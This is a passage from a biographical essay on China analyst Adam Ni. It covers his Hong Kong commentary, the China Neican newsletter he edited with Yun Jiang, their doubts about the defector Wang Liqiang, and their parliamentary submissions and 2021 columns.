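In 2019 he turned to Hong Kong, where protests against a bill allowing extradition to mainland China had grown into a revolt against the city's government. The title of his 15 August article for The Conversation, as Ni lists it, said Beijing was "moving to stamp out" the protests but "may have already lost the city for good". Beijing did stamp them out, mainly through the national security law it imposed in June 2020 and the arrests that followed. Whether it lost the city depends on whether losing means losing public support or losing control. In November 2019 voters gave pro-democracy candidates control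 of 17 of the 18 district councils, a severe verdict on the government. Beijing then rewrote the election rules, and its hold on Hong Kong is now tighter than it was before the protests.

The second article appeared on ABC News on 20 November 2019, while police were besieging protesters at the Polytechnic University. Its title called violence "the new normal" for both sides, but that was true only briefly. The streets were calmer around the council elections four days later, the pandemic reduced the crowds from January, and large protests all but ended after the security law.

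## China Neican and the China Policy Centre, 2019 to the present

From late 2019 Ni wrote mostly with Yun Jiang. Of the eleven articles, chapters and submissions he lists after his November 2019 piece on Hong Kong, he wrote seven with Jiang, two with Gill and two alone.

Jiang had just left the Australian Public Service after eight years. According to UTS, she speaks Mandarin and has master's degrees in public policy and diplomacy from ANU. She works on Chinese Australians and on geoeconomics, the use of trade and investment for political ends. With her knowledge of the Treasury and his of the PLA, they could cover a good deal of Chinese politics together. In December 2019 they wrote for China Brief about the party's annual economic planning meeting, a subject Ni had not written about before.

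### The newsletter and the centre

*Neican* (内参), or "internal reference", is the Chinese name for confidential reports for senior officials on subjects too sensitive for the public. Jiang and Ni borrowed the name for a newsletter open to everyone. They started it because, as they wrote in April 2020, many people were "drowning in China news and analyses". Each week they picked a few developments and explained them briefly, with links and the important Chinese terms beside the English.

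A typical issue had three or four items. In June 2020 Jiang and Ni discussed a leaked talk by Cai Xia, a retired professor at the CCP's school for senior officials, who thought China's political system was beyond repair. The party expelled her two months later. The China Story's *China Neican* (2020), the issue of 2 November, covered a meeting of the party's Central Committee, the next five-year plan, disinformation, and the alliance between opponents of the CCP and supporters of Donald Trump. It also pointed readers to a short video by Ni. An issue that Ni posted in June 2021 ended with a lighter item about Chinese growers planting kiwifruit vines that smugglers had taken from New Zealand. New Zealand's own kiwifruit industry began with vines from China in 1904.

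From 19 April 2020 the newsletter also ran as a column on The China Story, the ANU website that Ni and Jiang were editing. The site's archive has 37 issues for the 37 weeks to the end of that year. In 2021 the column became irregular, with no issues archived for April or May. The newsletter itself may have continued during those gaps, because Ni and Jiang also sent it directly to subscribers.

Both were directors of the China Policy Centre, which Ni said aimed to inform public discussion and policy debate about China. It is hard to find much work by the centre that was not also theirs. It seems to have been a small body that gave two independent-minded analysts an institutional name, which is useful for submissions to parliamentary committees.

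### The Wang Liqiang case

China Neican first got national attention soon after it started. On 23 November 2019, Australian newspapers and the television programme *60 Minutes* introduced Wang Liqiang, a 27-year-old seeking asylum, as "the first Chinese operative to ever blow his cover". According to John Power's December 2019 article for the South China Morning Post, *Did Australia's China paranoia make 'spy' Wang Liqiang's claims too easy to believe?*, Wang claimed to have worked with a front company that infiltrated Hong Kong's universities and media, coordinated a "cyber army" to influence elections in Taiwan, and ordered the kidnapping of one of the five Hong Kong booksellers who disappeared in 2015. He also said he had met the head of a spy ring in Australia.

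Two days later Ni and Jiang published a post arguing that the story was "unconvincing so far". They were writing "with great care", as The China Project's *A defected Chinese spy's sketchy story* quoted them that day, because Wang and his family might be in danger. The Canberra Times reported their reasons:

- Wang's claims were general and vague, and the operations he described in Hong Kong and Taiwan were already on the public record.
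- He did not seem to understand Hong Kong politics well.
- He got the name of the CMC's Joint Staff Department wrong, although that department conducts military intelligence operations.
- His age and expertise made it unlikely that he had run a "cyber army", and he did not describe cyber operations as a specialist would.
- At 27 he must have been junior, yet he claimed a large part in several high-profile operations, in different places and within a short time.
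- It was surprising that China would let his wife and child live in Australia, and that he would travel there himself on a holiday visa.
- His fake South Korean passport looked amateurish. He said he had received it for meddling in Taiwan's elections, but there was no evidence that he spoke Korean.
- He appeared not to speak English, which an operative in Hong Kong would have needed.

These reasons are not equally strong. The visa and the family prove little, since intelligence services make odd decisions and a man planning to defect would want his family out of China. The wrong name is more damaging. Ni was well placed to notice it because he had written with Gill that May about the organisation of the Strategic Support Force. The World Socialist Web Site (2019), which regarded the affair as part of an "anti-China campaign", cited a report in *The Australian* that Ni had found the same kind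 of mistake four times in one document. The first reason also matters, because anyone who followed the news could have told a story made from public facts.

Ni and Jiang allowed that there might be innocent explanations for "some or all" of this. It was the total that made them sceptical.

Alex Joske, a China analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replied that they were "jumping the gun" and making assumptions without having seen Wang's full statement, which Joske had reviewed. He too noticed Wang's youth, lack of military rank and unusual route into intelligence, but he found support for some of Wang's claims, including his link with Xiang Xin, the head of a Hong Kong investment company. Joske also saw reasons to doubt Beijing's account that Wang was a convicted fraudster who had left China on a fake passport.

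That complaint about method was fair. Ni and Jiang were judging Wang's credibility from what journalists had chosen to publish, and a long statement might have answered some of their points. But the newspapers had asked the public to believe Wang on the same partial evidence, and Ni and Jiang were right to qualify their verdict with "so far", since they had reached it in two days.

*Analysing Wang Liqiang's claims about China's military networks* (The Strategist, 2019) offered a different reply. It argued that Wang had never claimed to be a professional intelligence officer, that Chinese agencies often use amateurs and "cutouts" (go-betweens who keep an officer and a source apart), and that the valuable part of his story was the accusation against Xiang.

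If Wang was a go-between, or cutout, several of the pair's doubts lose force, because nobody would expect him to have rank, good English or professional habits. But in a look back at the case, published on The China Story in November 2021, Ni and Jiang pointed out that a cutout would hardly have had access to so much intelligence, and that *60 Minutes* had plainly called him a spy. The first point is a good answer, since cutouts are used to limit what each person knows.

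Within a fortnight, official opinion had moved closer to theirs. Power cited a *Daily Telegraph* report that Australian intelligence officials had told Prime Minister Scott Morrison that Wang was not a spy "at a level that would attract any interest from Australia". That wording does not rule out a minor connection.

Taiwanese authorities opened an investigation into Xiang and his wife, Kung Ching, in November 2019, and some people took this as proof that Wang was genuine. Xiang's company denied the spying allegations. Two years later it emerged that prosecutors would not charge the couple with spying, for lack of evidence. Ni and Jiang called this "odd" if Wang had really been an intelligence goldmine. The decision does count against Wang, but not heavily. Prosecutors had decided that they could not prove a case against two other people, when many of the likely records and witnesses were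 in mainland China, and had not ruled on whether Wang was telling the truth.

In January 2023 Australian media reported that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed government visa decisions, had rejected Wang's claim for protection and had not accepted that he was a spy. Ni and Jiang had been right to doubt him on the main question. The tribunal assessed Wang's account and the danger he would face in China, so its decision does not establish what Xiang did or whether Wang ever ran errands for someone in Chinese intelligence.

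By 2021 the pair had become much harsher about the journalists than about Wang. They wrote that the holes in his account should be evident to anyone with "rudimentary knowledge of national security". That overstates the case, since they had been cautious themselves and the point about the Joint Staff Department took more than rudimentary knowledge. Their complaint that a correction rarely catches up with a sensational story has held up better.

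### Foreign influence and the submissions to parliament

Ni and Jiang doubted one defector, but they still thought foreign interference was real. Ni had signed the 2018 open letter warning about the CCP's activities in Australia. In February 2020 he and Jiang published "Confronting Foreign Influence in Australia" in The Diplomat's magazine, and the next month they made the first of Ni's four listed submissions to parliamentary inquiries.

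| Date in 2020 | Subject of the inquiry | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Foreign interference through social media | A successor committee reported in August 2023, four months after the government banned TikTok from its own devices |
| 9 April | Making Australia's trade and investment more diverse | China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley the next month |
| 30 April | Targeted sanctions for human rights abuses | Parliament passed a law in December 2021 that made such sanctions easier to use |
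| 23 September | Australia's Foreign Relations Bill | Parliament passed it in December 2020; the foreign minister used it in April 2021 to cancel Victoria's Belt and Road agreements |

The Foreign Relations Bill gave the foreign minister power to cancel agreements that Australian states, councils and public universities had made with foreign governments. Victoria, for example, had signed up to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Later events show that the pair had chosen inquiries that mattered, though not that their submissions changed anyone's mind, since committees receive dozens. The trade inquiry was the best timed, coming weeks before China began restricting one Australian product after another.

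Three weeks after the last submission, Jiang gave evidence to a Senate inquiry into the problems of Australia's diaspora communities. Senator Eric Abetz asked her and two other Chinese Australian witnesses to condemn the CCP unconditionally. No other witnesses faced such a demand, and the three objected to it as a loyalty test. The China Story published an article on "Senator Abetz's loyalty test" a week later and, in November, another on loyalty tests.

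Ni had argued in 2018 that Chinese Australians needed protection from Beijing, and the column now also defended them against Australian politicians. The two positions are compatible, but critics of the Australian government and critics of China each tended to take up only one.

### The column in 2021

Identifying Ni's own views in the column takes care, because The China Story credits each issue to the editor who posted it, who may not have written every item. Most items use "we" and express both editors' views, but a few are clearly individual. The November 2021 item on a speech by former prime minister Paul Keating opens with "Yun here", so its views are Jiang's alone. Jiang agreed with Keating that intelligence agencies had too much influence over China policy, but disagreed that Taiwan was an internal matter for China.

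Ni probably wrote the June 2021 item on the CCP's hundredth anniversary, since he posted the issue and the item is partly in the first person ("What worries me"). He summarised the party's message as saying that its success was inevitable, its past was glorious, and China would again be powerful and respected under its leadership. He objected that this left out chance, complexity and the "darker aspects" of the party's record. Ni had also written an article in August 2020 about the shadow of China's dynastic past over Xi's rule, so the interest in history may have started with him.

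The pair returned to the argument that November, when the Central Committee adopted the party's third resolution on history. They thought it served to justify the party's monopoly of power and to prepare for Xi's third term as leader, which he received in October 2022. Most observers also expected a third term, but Ni and Jiang added a count of the text. It ran to 37,000 Chinese characters, and 67% of the words assessing the different periods of party history dealt with Xi's nine years in charge. Party documents usually dwell on the current leader, but two thirds is a large share for nine years of a century-long history.

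Ni and Jiang divided the work more visibly on economic policy. In August 2021 a top party commission took up "common prosperity", Xi's slogan for narrowing the gap between rich and poor. The column covered it in a short item, probably by Jiang, that referred readers to "Adam's take", Ni's longer treatment, and to his translation. In November the pair described common prosperity as the domestic half of Xi's vision for the future, with strength abroad as the other half. Officials eased the campaign once the economy slowed in 2022.

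Two weeks after the common prosperity item, Jiang and Ni covered draft rules on the algorithms that decide what people see online. The internet regulator wanted to ban designs that addict users or lead them to spend too much. The final rules, which took effect in March 2022, kept that ban and required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations.

In the column, Ni revised his earlier view of China's nuclear arsenal, whose growth he and Gill had called "slow but steady" in 2018. In November 2021 the Pentagon estimated that China might have 700 deliverable warheads by 2027 and was perhaps aiming for at least 1,000 by 2030. Ni and Jiang called this "astonishing", given that most public estimates a year earlier had been around 300. They attributed the expansion to rivalry with the United States and to Beijing's doubts about whether its deterrent was credible. The second reason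 fits Ni's earlier work on survivable missiles and helps explain why a government might want many more warheads without planning to use them first.

The column's criticism of Australia grew sharper as the 2022 election approached. Ni and Jiang wrote that an "external" threat gave the party in power an advantage, because the opposition could not attack foreign policy without seeming disloyal. They mocked the defence minister, Peter Dutton, for reviving the domino theory when he said China would turn to Japan's Senkaku islands after taking Taiwan. They remained critical of Beijing too, and in the same month accused the CCP of hiding its crimes.

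The May 2022 election result ran counter to that argument. The government had talked a great deal about China but lost, and the Liberal Party's own review found larger swings against the party in seats with many voters of Chinese ancestry. Ni and Jiang's argument that pressure to agree leads to worse policy is stronger, since it does not depend on who wins.

### Since December 2021

The last column on The China Story is dated 1 December 2021 and covers riots in Solomon Islands, the domino theory and China's dispute with Lithuania. It is also the latest issue of China Neican with a firm date. The website continued without the column and, in February 2025, posted an update on its future.

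The newsletter may have continued for a time at its own address. It had begun on Substack and later moved to Ghost, another publishing platform. Ghost's undated directory entry for *China Neican* advertises "analyses, translations, digests and guides" but names no editor.

Jiang has left China Neican. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, which made her its first China Matters Fellow, calls her a "former editor" of the newsletter but still a managing editor of the China Story blog, so she probably left around the time the column ended or soon after. She later became an adjunct fellow at the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, and she is also a former director of the China Policy Centre. There is no dated sign of activity by the centre after 2020, and it may well be dormant.

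Ni's current job is not on the public record. An undated Jamestown Foundation profile lists him as co-editor of China Neican, and his own website covers nothing after 2020. The last dated work that is certainly his alone is the August 2021 commentary and translation on common prosperity.
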